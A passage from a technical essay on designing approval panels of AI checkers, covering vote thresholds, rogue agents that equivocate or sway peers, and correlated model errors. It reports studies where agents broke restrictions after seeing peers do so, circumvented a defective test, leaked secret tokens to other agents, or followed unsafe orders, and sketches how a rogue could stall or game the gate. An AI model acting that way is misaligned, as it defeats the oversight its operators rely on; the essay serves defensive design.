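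Neither method works well against an attacker who picks the cases. He and Yu point out that a budget measured on routine changes no longer holds if an attacker can study the checkers and then submit the rare requests that fool them. The average error rate has the same weakness. A sensible procedure is to measure a and e on deliberately difficult forgeries, use the budgets to discard any N that fails with the expected number of rogues, and choose the remaining N with the lowest average loss.

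### Abstentions and missing votes

In He and Yu's protocol, a checker can abstain when it can't reach a verdict, for example because the vendor register is offline. An abstention has the same effect on the payment as a rejection, but is recorded separately. This helps with later diagnosis, because three abstentions suggest a broken data source, while three rejections suggest a bad invoice. If an action fails to reach N approvals, the system doesn't conclude that the action was wrong.

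Missing answers do more harm under strict rules. If each checker in the running example independently fails to answer 5% of the time, the share of genuine invoices that pass falls from 92% to 84% under 4-of-5, but only from 99% to just under 98% under 3-of-5.

Counting only the checkers that answer, for instance by requiring a majority of the votes received, weakens the rule whenever checkers go missing. If two of the five time out and a rogue is among the remaining three, the rule becomes 2-of-3, and forged invoices pass 19% of the time instead of 5%. If only the rogue answers, it decides alone. An attacker who controls one checker could then overload or crash the others instead of compromising them.

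With N fixed at three of the full five, the same outage has the opposite effect. All three remaining checkers have to approve, so a forged invoice passes only 1% of the time, but the rogue can block every genuine payment until the others return. This is usually the better way for a payment system to fail. A company that can't tolerate the interruption can keep reserve checkers and call one in when a checker doesn't respond. It must never call one in to replace a checker that voted no, because the proposer could then again keep trying checkers until enough approve.

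### Stricter rules for actions that can't be undone

N should be set separately for each type of action, because κ differs between them. Suppose κ is 40 for a transfer that the company can never recall, so the transfer needs 4-of-5 approval. If the bank could recover 90% of the money from a mistaken transfer, the cost of a false approval would fall to a tenth, κ would fall to 4, and 3-of-5 would be enough.

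The cloud prototype by He and Yu applies this idea automatically. It gives each proposed change a consequence score based on how many systems the change affects, how much privilege it uses, how irreversible it is, how sensitive the data are and how uncertain the system's own readings are. A higher score raises the approval threshold. In their example of an irreversible mistake, an agent that needs to free disk space deletes a folder called "active" because it believes the folder holds unfinished backups. The folder actually contains the database's only usable restore points. Ordinary access controls allow the deletion because the command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it.

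The score has to come from a trusted component, since a proposer that could label its own actions as reversible would choose its own threshold. Limits based on payment amount should apply to running totals, or an agent could split one large transfer into ten small ones.

Raising N without enlarging the panel blocks more forged invoices but also rejects more genuine ones. Enlarging the panel as well can improve both rates. If errors are independent, moving from 4-of-5 to 5-of-7 raises approval of genuine invoices from 91.9% to 97.4% and lowers approval of forged ones from 0.046% to 0.018%, but it requires two more checks for each action.

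### Handing the decision to a person

A gate can also refer an invoice to a person instead of paying or refusing it. The company might pay invoices with four or five approvals, refuse those with none or one, and refer those with two or three. In the running example, 8.1% of genuine invoices and 8.1% of forged ones would go to a person.

Whether escalation helps depends on the reviewer's accuracy. If the reviewer has the same error rates as a checker, the system approves 0.86% of forged invoices and 99.1% of genuine ones, the same as a plain 3-of-5 rule with no reviewer. If the reviewer errs only 1% of the time, false approvals and false rejections both fall to 0.13%. Escalation is therefore worthwhile only if the reviewer does something the checkers can't, such as telephoning the supplier.

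Reviewers also get tired. He and Yu warn that people who look at dozens of harmless requests an hour start approving carelessly. At 1,000 invoices a day, the scheme above sends about 81 to the reviewer, and if 1% of all invoices are forged, on average fewer than one of those 81 will be. A rogue checker can add to this load by rejecting every genuine invoice, which raises the share that needs human review from 8% to 34%. It might then slip a forged invoice into the queue.

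In He and Yu's July paper, the system escalates requests mainly when the panel's measured error rates no longer apply. It sends a request to a person without relying on the vote if the request is of an unfamiliar type, a checker is running a different model version, or the checkers' sources overlap more than they did in testing. If the error estimates have expired, the system can also fall back on requiring M − f approvals (six of seven when f = 1) until somebody repeats the tests.

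### The cost of checking and waiting

Checkers can work at the same time or one after another. Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchies pass a project upwards and stop at the first rejection, while their polyarchies stop at the first approval. A hierarchy makes the same decisions as a committee that requires unanimity, but with fewer evaluations. With five checkers in sequence, a forged invoice gets 1.1 checks on average and a genuine one 4.1, compared with five each when all the checkers work at once.

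Stopping early works for any N. Under 4-of-5, the gate can stop as soon as it has four approvals or two rejections, which takes an average of 2.2 checks for a forged invoice and 4.3 for a genuine one. Since nearly all invoices are genuine, the company saves only about 15% of its checking cost, and it has to wait for about four checks in a row instead of one round of simultaneous checks. Sah and Stiglitz similarly conclude that sequential review is better for firms when evaluations are expensive, but a committee is better when delays are costly.

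Stopping at the first rejection reduces the number of checks per candidate, but it doesn't make false rejections less likely. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents that keep producing candidates until one passes a series of checks. Each candidate is as likely to pass as before, so the agent has to produce just as many. Under 5-of-5, for example, a genuine invoice would need 1.7 submissions on average, even if the panel judged it afresh each time.

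In He and Yu's prototype, AI checkers added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk. That is short for many actions, such as processing an invoice, but very slow for systems that normally commit changes within milliseconds. In their July paper, they suggest running the action in a sandbox during the vote and holding back its outside effects, such as messages to other systems, until enough approvals arrive. Another option is to store approvals for routine requests and reuse them until the policy or the evidence changes. For payments, only approvals for low-risk steps, such as looking up a balance, could be reused.

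## What happens when the agents talk before they vote

In the calculations so far, each checker examined the invoice alone and sent a sealed vote to the gate. Many multi-agent systems have no gate. Their agents exchange messages, revise their views and act once they agree. Other systems keep the gate but let the checkers discuss the invoice before they vote. In both cases, a compromised agent can tell different agents different things and change honest agents' minds, which it can't do when the votes are sealed.

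### Why three agents can't tolerate one liar

Suppose the company removes the gate and leaves three checkers, A, B and C, to decide by message whether to pay. A examines the invoice and reports its verdict to the other two. If B and C are both honest, they must reach the same decision. If A is honest, every other honest checker must follow A's verdict.

Agent A tells agent B to pay. B asks agent C what A said, and C replies that A said to refuse. B has to consider both that A told them different things and that C is lying about what A said.

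- C is the rogue and has misquoted A. Since A is honest, B has to pay.
- A is the rogue and gave B and C different verdicts. B and C may then decide either way, as long as they decide alike.

B sees the same messages whether A or C is the liar. It has to pay if C is the liar, so it will also pay if A is. But if A is the liar, A has told C to refuse, and B reports to C that A said to pay. By the same reasoning, C refuses, so one honest checker pays and the other doesn't. Asking again doesn't help, because the liar can repeat the lie.

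An agent equivocates when it tells different agents different things about the same matter. Adding a fourth checker, D, defeats equivocation here. B, C and D each compare three reports: the verdict A gave them directly and the verdicts the other two say they received from A. If C is lying, B still has two matching reports, one from A and one from D, so it pays. If A is lying, B, C and D honestly report what A told them, so they all hold the same three reports and find the same majority.

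Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved the general result in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), they retold it as a story about generals who must agree on a plan when some of them are traitors, which is why engineers call an agent that may misbehave in any way "Byzantine". Anand and Pappas restate the theorem in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) for a network in which every agent can reliably reach every other: an algorithm that guarantees agreement among M agents, f of them Byzantine, exists if and only if M ≥ 3f + 1. Exact agreement also takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages.

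Digital signatures help the honest agents if messages arrive on time. B and C could show each other the verdicts A signed, which would prove that A had contradicted itself, so both could refuse by default. When there is no limit on how late messages can arrive, signatures no longer remove the need for the larger panel.

### Deriving the bound from overlapping groups

A second way to derive M ≥ 3f + 1 shows why. Suppose anyone who collects N signed approvals for a version of an invoice may pay that version. A quorum is a group of N checkers, the minimum needed to approve a payment.

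The rogues may stay silent, and a silent checker looks the same as a slow one. To be sure of ever finishing, the system can't require more than M − f approvals:

$$N \le M - f$$

Two quorums might also approve two different versions, as they did for the company with two gates. To rule this out, they have to share at least one honest checker. Two groups of N drawn from M checkers share at least 2N − M members, and this overlap must exceed the number of rogues:

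$$2N - M \ge f + 1$$

Putting the largest permitted N, which is M − f, into the second condition gives 2(M − f) − M ≥ f + 1, or

$$M \ge 3f + 1$$

The smallest panel that can withstand one rogue has four checkers and N = 3. Any two groups of three then share at least two checkers, and at least one of those is honest. With five checkers, N has to be 4, because two groups of three might share only the rogue. Withstanding two rogues takes at least seven checkers, with N = 5.

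A single trusted gate reduces the required panel size to M ≥ 2f + 1. The gate holds one copy of the invoice and one list of votes, so a rogue that tells other agents different things doesn't change the count. The gate also doesn't have to wait for a silent checker, because it counts a missing vote as a rejection.

The company then relies on one machine. If it doesn't trust that machine, it can run several copies of the gate, but the copies have to exchange messages to agree with each other. It would need four copies to tolerate one faulty one, while the panel of checkers could stay at five. This is usually worthwhile, because the gate is a simple program and four copies cost far less than extra AI checkers.

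### Language models at the agreement task

The theorem proves that some algorithm works, but not that language models will follow such an algorithm if someone simply asks them to agree.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *CAN AI AGENTS AGREE?*, tested this with about the easiest possible agreement task. Each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on any one of those numbers. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposal with a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two fairly small open models.

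Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without any rogue ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the larger model and 15.8% for the smaller one. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time, and groups of 16 succeeded 33.3% of the time. The larger model's success rate was 75.4% when the prompt didn't mention possible malicious agents, but a warning that there might be some reduced it to 59.1%, although there were none.

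Berdoz et al. then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each number. They report that a single malicious agent was enough to make agreement collapse. The groups mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a wrong value.

The lone saboteur couldn't have done this with its vote, because a group of nine needs only six votes to stop and eight of the agents were honest. It must have kept the others from settling on one number, or from believing that they had. The rules also required it to send everyone the same message, so it couldn't equivocate. These agents therefore failed at a problem easier than the classical one. For the invoice panel, such a failure would mean a stalled payment, not a forged one. But under a 3-of-5 rule with a gate and perfectly accurate checkers, one rogue couldn't have stalled the payment either.

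Large models may behave differently from small ones. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that De Marzo and colleagues studied how large a group of AI agents can become before it splits into factions. The limit rose with the model's reasoning ability, and the strongest models stayed coordinated in groups of more than a thousand. Such groups hold together because agents tend to follow the majority, but this tendency could also lead a checker to repeat the other agents' error.

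### Removing extreme values

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and a growing number of malicious ones. All the agents used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an even smaller model, and saw only the previous round's proposals. The classical bound allows up to seven rogues with that many honest agents, but agreement often failed with two.

They then put a filter in front of each honest agent. It sorts the incoming numbers, removes the f smallest and the f largest, and passes the rest to the agent. In the older algorithms that the filter comes from, the agent then averages the numbers it receives.

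Suppose the five invoice checkers must agree on a risk score between 0 and 50. The four honest checkers' scores are 18, 20, 21 and 24. The rogue equivocates, telling two of them 50 and the other two 0.

1. The checkers that hear 50 hold 18, 20, 21, 24 and 50. They remove 18 and 50 and average the rest, which gives 21.7.
2. The checkers that hear 0 hold 0, 18, 20, 21 and 24. They remove 0 and 24 and get 19.7.
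3. In the next round, the rogue sends the same two numbers. The first pair arrives at 21.0 and the second at 20.3.

The gap between the honest checkers shrinks from 6 to 2 to 0.7, and after a third round all four scores are 21 to the nearest whole number. Without the filter, the first round would have left one pair at 26.6 and the other at 16.6.

The filter works without identifying the rogue, though it sometimes removes honest numbers. With at most f rogues, any rogue value that survives has an honest value at or above it and another at or below it, so the rogue can move the average within the honest range but not outside it. Sending less extreme values doesn't help the rogue in this example, since 24 and 18 produce the same averages as 50 and 0.

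The table shows how often Anand and Pappas's agents agreed. Each figure is based on ten trials. Temperature controls how random a model's output is.

| Temperature | No rogue, no filter | Two rogues, no filter | Two rogues, filter | Four rogues, no filter | Four rogues, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

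The unfiltered results vary too much to put much weight on any single figure, but the filter's advantage is hard to attribute to chance. Allowing up to 30 rounds instead of ten didn't reliably help the unfiltered agents. The designer also doesn't need to know the exact number of rogues. When the filter was set to remove the six highest and six lowest numbers, the agents agreed in every trial, whether there were zero, two or four rogues.

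The filter worked even with more rogues than the theorem allows, but mainly because the attack was easy to filter. The rogues didn't know that a filter existed and pushed their numbers towards 0 or 50, the extremes that it removes. Anand and Pappas warn that an adversary proposing values inside the honest range could evade it. A fixed averaging rule would still converge under that attack, as in the example above, but convergence isn't guaranteed when a language model picks its next number freely.

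This filter adds nothing to a plain approve-or-reject vote. If the gate removed one vote from each end of five and took the majority of the remaining three, it would approve exactly when at least three agents did, which is already the 3-of-5 rule. Filtering is useful when the agents must agree on a quantity, such as a risk score or how much of a disputed bill to pay.

### Judging the answer instead of the sender's confidence

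Written answers have no largest or smallest value to remove, so Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, have each agent rate its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1 instead of sorting them. The agent discards up to a fixed number of the lowest-rated answers, but only those it rates below its own, and then revises its own answer in light of the rest. The process stops after six rounds.

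They compared this with an earlier method, CP-WBFT, in which agents report their own confidence and the group favours confident answers. Most tests used seven agents: four strong, two weak but honest, and one malicious agent that gave poor answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. The test with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, used four strong agents and three malicious ones. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy before and after the exchange, in networks where every agent could message every other agent.

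| Test | Strong model | Favouring reported confidence | Each agent rates the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 100 problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Commonsense questions, 30 items | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 (mathematics) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

The first method fails for the same reason as the approval screens that merge agents' confidence into one weighted score: the malicious agent vouches for itself. However, Lee and colleagues tested only an attack designed to exploit that weakness. Their method also depends on the agents being good judges. An overconfident agent that is wrong may rate the correct answers below its own and discard them.

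GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem before any exchange, so the last row interests me more as a comparison with no discussion than as a comparison of methods.

Sealed votes under a 4-of-7 rule would therefore have been right every time, even with three rogues on the panel. When the strong agents talked first, their accuracy fell to 93% with the better of the two filters. Weaker agents have more to gain from talking. On MATH-500, a larger set of mathematics problems, the exchange with ratings raised the weak agents' accuracy from 42% to 55% and the strong agents' from 68% to 72%, despite the malicious agent.

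### How one rogue can turn other votes

A gate protects the vote count, but it doesn't stop the checkers from influencing each other. If they talk before voting, a rogue agent can try to change the honest checkers' votes.

Check Point, which sells security products for AI agents, measured how much teammates can influence an agent. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, its researcher Laurmaa describes an agent on a finance team. The agent had to write a report that required a file from a folder its instructions prohibited it from opening. To obey the rule, it had to say it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step, it read a message board with updates from ten teammates. Only the tested agent ran on a model. The researchers scripted the teammates' messages, so they could change one thing at a time and run each condition hundreds of times.

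Direct persuasion backfired. The agent opened the folder in 33% of runs with no pressure, but in only 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% after an argument about costs and benefits, and 17% after a request to return a favour.

Teammates' example influenced the agent even though argument hadn't. In these runs, teammates first promised to obey the rule, then later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and asked for nothing. One such reversal raised the violation rate from 33% to 48%. In the main series, which had its own baseline, the rate rose from 44% with no reversals to 74% with four and 98% with eight. The agent broke the rule more than 400 times after at least one reversal. It never named a teammate as the reason, and in about 90% of those cases it gave no explanation.

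The experiment used only one model and one scenario, and Check Point sells a product meant to block this kind of behaviour. The researchers also tuned the scenario so that the agent began close to undecided, when a push has the most effect. One rogue agent acting under its own name could stage far fewer than eight reversals among ten teammates. The scripting is less of a worry, because messages from agents that had really broken the rule were just as influential in a follow-up.

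A rough calculation shows how such influence could affect the invoice panel. Suppose the five checkers vote openly, one after another, under the 3-of-5 rule, and the rogue goes first and approves a forged invoice. Four reversals added 30 percentage points in the main series, or 7.5 each, so the calculation adds 7.5 points to an honest checker's 10% chance of approving the forgery for each approval the checker sees. The invoice then passes about 19% of the time, compared with 5% when votes are sealed. The direction of this change is more reliable than its size, because the 7.5 points come from a different task and the calculation ignores the restraining effect of visible rejections.

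Other experiments found similar results, with large differences between models. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports on a preprint by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, who gave coding agents a defective automated test and told them not to circumvent it. In one team experiment, 94% of the agents that had seen a colleague's accepted shortcut broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work. In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds after one planted violation, although warnings from agents that kept the rule limited the spread. Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, identified the defective test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut.

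TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* describes trials by the research company AE Studio. Coding agents had to guard a secret token while other agents on a forum offered to trade the solution to their task for it. The coding agents leaked the token in 15% of 181 trials, compared with 2% on ordinary forums. GPT-6.1 Sol refused every such request in 50 trials, while cheaper models accounted for many of the leaks. Measuring accuracy alone won't show whether a model gives in to other agents, so a company choosing checkers should also test how each candidate votes after seeing its colleagues vote wrongly.

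Science News reports on a 2026 conference paper in which agents cast as subordinates were easier to persuade than those cast as bosses, and more willing to follow unsafe requests from their superiors. A "lead checker" on a panel is therefore an especially valuable target for an attacker, because the other agents are more likely to follow it.

### What discussion is good for

Sealed votes prevent agents from sharing what they learn. Suppose one of five honest checkers phones the supplier and learns that the account number is false. Its vote still counts as only one rejection. If the forgery fools each of the other four 30% of the time, the payment still goes through under the 3-of-5 rule about 8% of the time, although a single message from the first checker could have prevented it.

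Whether language models make good use of such messages depends on the task. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven decision rules while keeping everything else the same. Three agents running on the same Llama 3 model discussed each question. Under the consensus rules, they revised one shared answer until enough of them agreed, while under the voting rules they talked for three rounds and then voted on several candidate answers.

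Consensus did better than voting on knowledge tests, by an average of 2.8 percentage points, but voting did better on reasoning tests, by an average of 13.2 points. Voting's lead varied widely between reasoning tests. It was 26.4 points on a set of murder mysteries and 0.2 on a set of general multistep questions. Checking an invoice involves both looking up facts and reasoning about them, so neither result applies directly.

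On a reading test that included questions the text didn't answer, Kaesberg and colleagues found that agents recognised those questions better under consensus than under voting, and better still under the stricter rules. They also found that a plausible answer with a few false statements in it, which is what a good forgery would be, could easily pass a vote, while repeated checking under consensus tended to catch the errors. But when the agents could approve as many answers as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59% of those discussions ended without a decision. Checkers that approve this readily would make *a* and *g* nearly equal.

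On the general multistep questions, accuracy tended to fall as the number of rounds of discussion before the vote increased from one to ten, although it jumped at the last step. Adding agents tended to raise it. Agents that had seen the whole discussion also challenged its result less often, by 60% on the same questions. If the gate sends an invoice to another reviewer, that reviewer should probably see the invoice and the evidence before reading the debate about them.

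None of these groups contained a rogue agent, so the gains from discussion were shown only among honest agents. A designer has to weigh those gains against the damage that Lee and colleagues measured when one or more participants were malicious.

### Independent first votes

As a compromise, every checker can commit to a verdict before it hears from the others. Kaesberg and colleagues tried two versions of this. When each agent wrote its own first draft before the discussion, accuracy on the multistep questions rose by 3.3 points. When the agents also stopped conversing and saw only one another's latest solutions between rounds, it rose by 7.4 points. The answers became less alike in both versions, which fits the explanation that agents otherwise tend to refine whatever the first speaker proposed.

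Sharing arguments but hiding verdicts had the opposite effect, making the agents' answers more similar and lowering their accuracy by 6.4 points. Hiding the final "approve" or "reject" is apparently not enough to keep judgements independent if the shared reasoning leads every agent to the same conclusion.

A trusted gate can collect all five first votes and reveal none of them until the last one arrives or the deadline passes. If there is no trusted gate, each checker can publish a hash of its vote combined with a long random number, then disclose the vote and the number once everyone has published. Without the random number, anyone could hash the two possible votes and see which one matches.

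The company still has to decide how checkers may change their votes after the discussion. If they can switch freely, a persuasive rogue can talk them into approving a forged invoice. A safer rule lets checkers withdraw approvals but never add them. The checker that telephoned the supplier can then warn its colleagues, but the discussion can't give a forged invoice more approvals than it had in the sealed vote. With one rogue on the panel, the rate of false approvals under 3-of-5 therefore can't rise above 5.23%.

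The drawback is a greater risk of blocked payments, because a rogue can invent objections and talk honest checkers out of approving a genuine invoice. The gate can send any invoice that loses its majority during discussion to a person, who can check whether the objection was true. This one-way rule follows from the counting argument, and none of the experiments above tested it.

Keeping both sets of votes also lets the company monitor changes between them. Laurmaa recommends a review whenever several agents abandon the same restriction within a short time, and a record of which messages each agent had read before it acted. Since the agent in his experiment never named its teammates as a reason, asking a checker why it changed its vote may reveal nothing. If a log shows three rejections turning into approvals just after one colleague's message, an investigator would at least know where to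 look.

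## When the agents make the same mistakes

Sealed votes stop checkers from talking each other into an error, but several checkers can still reach the same wrong verdict separately. Nearly every false approval rate given so far assumes that this happens only by chance.

That assumption goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters err independently. Under these conditions, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows. If each voter errs 20% of the time, a majority of five errs 5.8% of the time, and a majority of 21 errs about 0.1% of the time.

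But if all 21 voters erred on the same cases, the majority would err 20% of the time, as often as any one of them. Real panels fall between these extremes.

### One shared cause

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply a model from reliability engineering to AI reviewers. The model's beta factor is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other components.

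In the running example, each honest checker approves 10% of forged invoices. Suppose a fifth of these approvals come from one shared cause, such as a blind spot in the language model that all five checkers use. The false approval rate under the 3-of-5 rule then follows in three steps.

1. The shared cause affects 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of forged invoices. All five checkers approve these.
2. On the other 98%, the checkers err independently. Each approves about 8.2% of them, which keeps its overall rate at 10%.
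3. With an error rate of 8.2%, at least three of five independent checkers approve a forgery 0.48% of the time. The total is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0048, or about 0.025.

The shared cause nearly triples the rate of approved forgeries, which was 0.86% without it. Stricter rules lose far more of their protection. The rate rises from 0.05% to 2% under 4-of-5, and from 0.001% to 2% under unanimity. Adding checkers doesn't help much. A 4-of-7 rule still approves 2.1% of forgeries, and no number of added checkers brings the rate below 2%, because each new one has the same blind spot.

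Two checkers with different blind spots can do better than any number of checkers that share one. If each misses 10% of forgeries, their errors are independent, and both must approve, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of forgeries get through. Ghanem and Al-Bander make the same comparison more generally but caution that nobody has measured the beta factor for AI reviewers. The one-fifth figure is therefore an illustration.

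Even a small shared cause of error can make the budget method for choosing N fail. If the company accepts only a 1% risk of exceeding its budget for wrong approvals, and a shared cause makes all the honest checkers approve 2% of forgeries, the budget must cover every honest checker. With one rogue as well, it must cover the whole panel, so no N can work for a panel of any size.

### How many votes a panel is worth

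A common way to summarise shared errors is to ask how many independent checkers would carry as much information as the panel. Record each vote as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let ρ be the correlation between any two checkers' records. If each checker errs with probability p, the share of wrong votes on a panel of M has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{M}\,[1 + (M-1)\rho]$$

For independent checkers, ρ is 0 and the bracket is 1. The effective number of votes is the size of the independent panel that would have the same variance:

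$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

As M grows, this approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, no panel is worth more than two votes. The shared cause above gives ρ = 0.18, so the five checkers are worth about 2.9 votes, and an unlimited number would be worth 5.4.

The measure is useful for comparing panels but a poor guide to false approvals, because it describes the spread of the average vote, while the gate depends on whether the votes reach a threshold. Three independent checkers who all had to agree would approve 0.1% of forged invoices. By this measure, the five checkers with the shared blind spot are equivalent to about three independent ones, yet they approve 2% when all five must agree.

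### Hard cases and the limit for a very large panel

Checkers can make the same mistakes even if they share no components, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose nine forgeries in ten are crude and each checker approves them 5% of the time, while one in ten is so convincing that each checker approves it 55% of the time. Each checker still approves 10% of forgeries on average. Even if the checkers judge each invoice independently, a 3-of-5 rule now approves 6% of forgeries. A larger panel deciding by majority does worse. With enough checkers, it would approve every convincing forgery, and the company would pay 10% of all forgeries, the same as with one checker.

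A widely used model lets difficulty vary smoothly instead of in two steps. Li and Hai apply it to committees of AI agents, and Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, apply it to groups of language models. In the version with equal correlations, each checker has an underlying score for each case:

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

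All the checkers share the term W, and each checker has its own ε. These variables are all independent and standard normal. A checker errs when its score falls below a cutoff, set so that a checker with accuracy p errs with probability 1 − p.

In a very large panel, the individual contributions average out, and W alone decides the majority. The majority errs when √ρ W falls below the cutoff, −Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Its error rate is therefore

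$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this limit is Φ(−0.84/0.77), or about 14%. A single checker errs 20% of the time, so adding infinitely many more would remove less than a third of the errors. Turkmen and colleagues prove that, in this model, even the best way of combining the votes has the same limit.

The ρ in this limit is the correlation between the checkers' scores, whereas the effective number of votes uses the correlation between their votes. A vote records only whether a score fell below the cutoff, so two checkers' votes are much less correlated than their scores. If each checker errs on 20% of cases and their scores have a correlation of 0.6, two checkers err together on 9.9% of cases, compared with 4% if they were independent. The correlation between their votes is then (0.099 − 0.04)/(0.2 − 0.04), or 0.37.

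Confusing the two correlations gives wrong answers. Five such checkers are worth 2.0 votes, but using 0.6 instead of 0.37 in the formula for effective votes would give 1.5. Using 0.37 instead of 0.6 in the formula for the infinite majority would give an error rate of 8%, when the correct rate is 14%.

The next table gives the false approval rates in the running example under both models.

| Rule | Independent errors | A fifth from one shared cause | Score correlation of 0.6 |
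|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 0% | 2.0% | 4.9% |

A score correlation of 0.6 removes most of the benefit of a 3-of-5 vote. Raising N still helps in this model, because some checkers usually notice even a convincing forgery, but it doesn't help against a blind spot that every checker has.

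### Programs written separately

Engineers have tested the independence assumption on software. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and a vote decides among the outputs. These programs shouldn't all contain the same error, unlike the Space Shuttle's four identical ones.

Knight and Leveson tested the idea in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities, working without communicating, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry, caused most of the shared failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment.

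Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to AI coding agents in 69 setups, which combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Each setup produced one program. The 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests then ran on a million random inputs. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The failures clustered around hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, even when the programs came from different agents or used different languages.

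Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues evaluated every possible group of three programs and took the majority output. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three, and 68% of the groups never failed. Voting would have helped far more if the programs had failed independently. With 387 failures per million each, two out of three would then fail on the same input less than once in a million tries.

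### Shared errors across language models

Buying models from several vendors does not make their errors fully independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied answers to multiple-choice questions from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

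Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Replacing checkers with more accurate models may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more similar.

These percentages can't go into either formula above. On an approve-or-reject vote, two checkers that are both wrong always give the same answer, so what matters is how often they are wrong on the same invoice. The results still show that models tend to err in the same direction, which is hard to explain by chance.

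Kim and colleagues also used one model to mark another's answers. The marker scored less accurate models too highly, particularly if they came from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. In the invoice pipeline, the proposer's model therefore matters as well as the checkers' models, because checkers may approve the invoice agent's misreading of a document if they would misread it too.

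### Nine judges and two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the votes of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. On two datasets, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a third, they chose the more likely of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

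On the main dataset, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The equivalent figures for the other two datasets were 2.35 and 2.48. On the main dataset, the majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation where the judges erred independently. On the other two, the best judge was more accurate than the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

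Kohli tried several remedies with little success. Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness changed almost nothing. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel's effective size to 1.9 votes. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority vote on another.

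The accuracy figures should be read with some caution. The datasets contain many items on which people disagree, so some of the judges' errors are minority opinions. Picking the best single judge also requires knowing the right answers in advance. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

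A larger panel did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on items from the same three sources and found that the panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes. It was worth somewhat more for estimating how human opinion divides on each item, up to 6.5 people by the most generous measure. The figure near two is the relevant one for an approval gate, which depends only on whether the votes are right.

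Other tasks gave similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, counted 2.6 effective votes from 21 combinations of model and prompt. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports 1.6 from five models, but it apparently derives this from how much the models' answers varied together, so it may count agreement on correct answers as dependence.

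### Correlation and the choice of N

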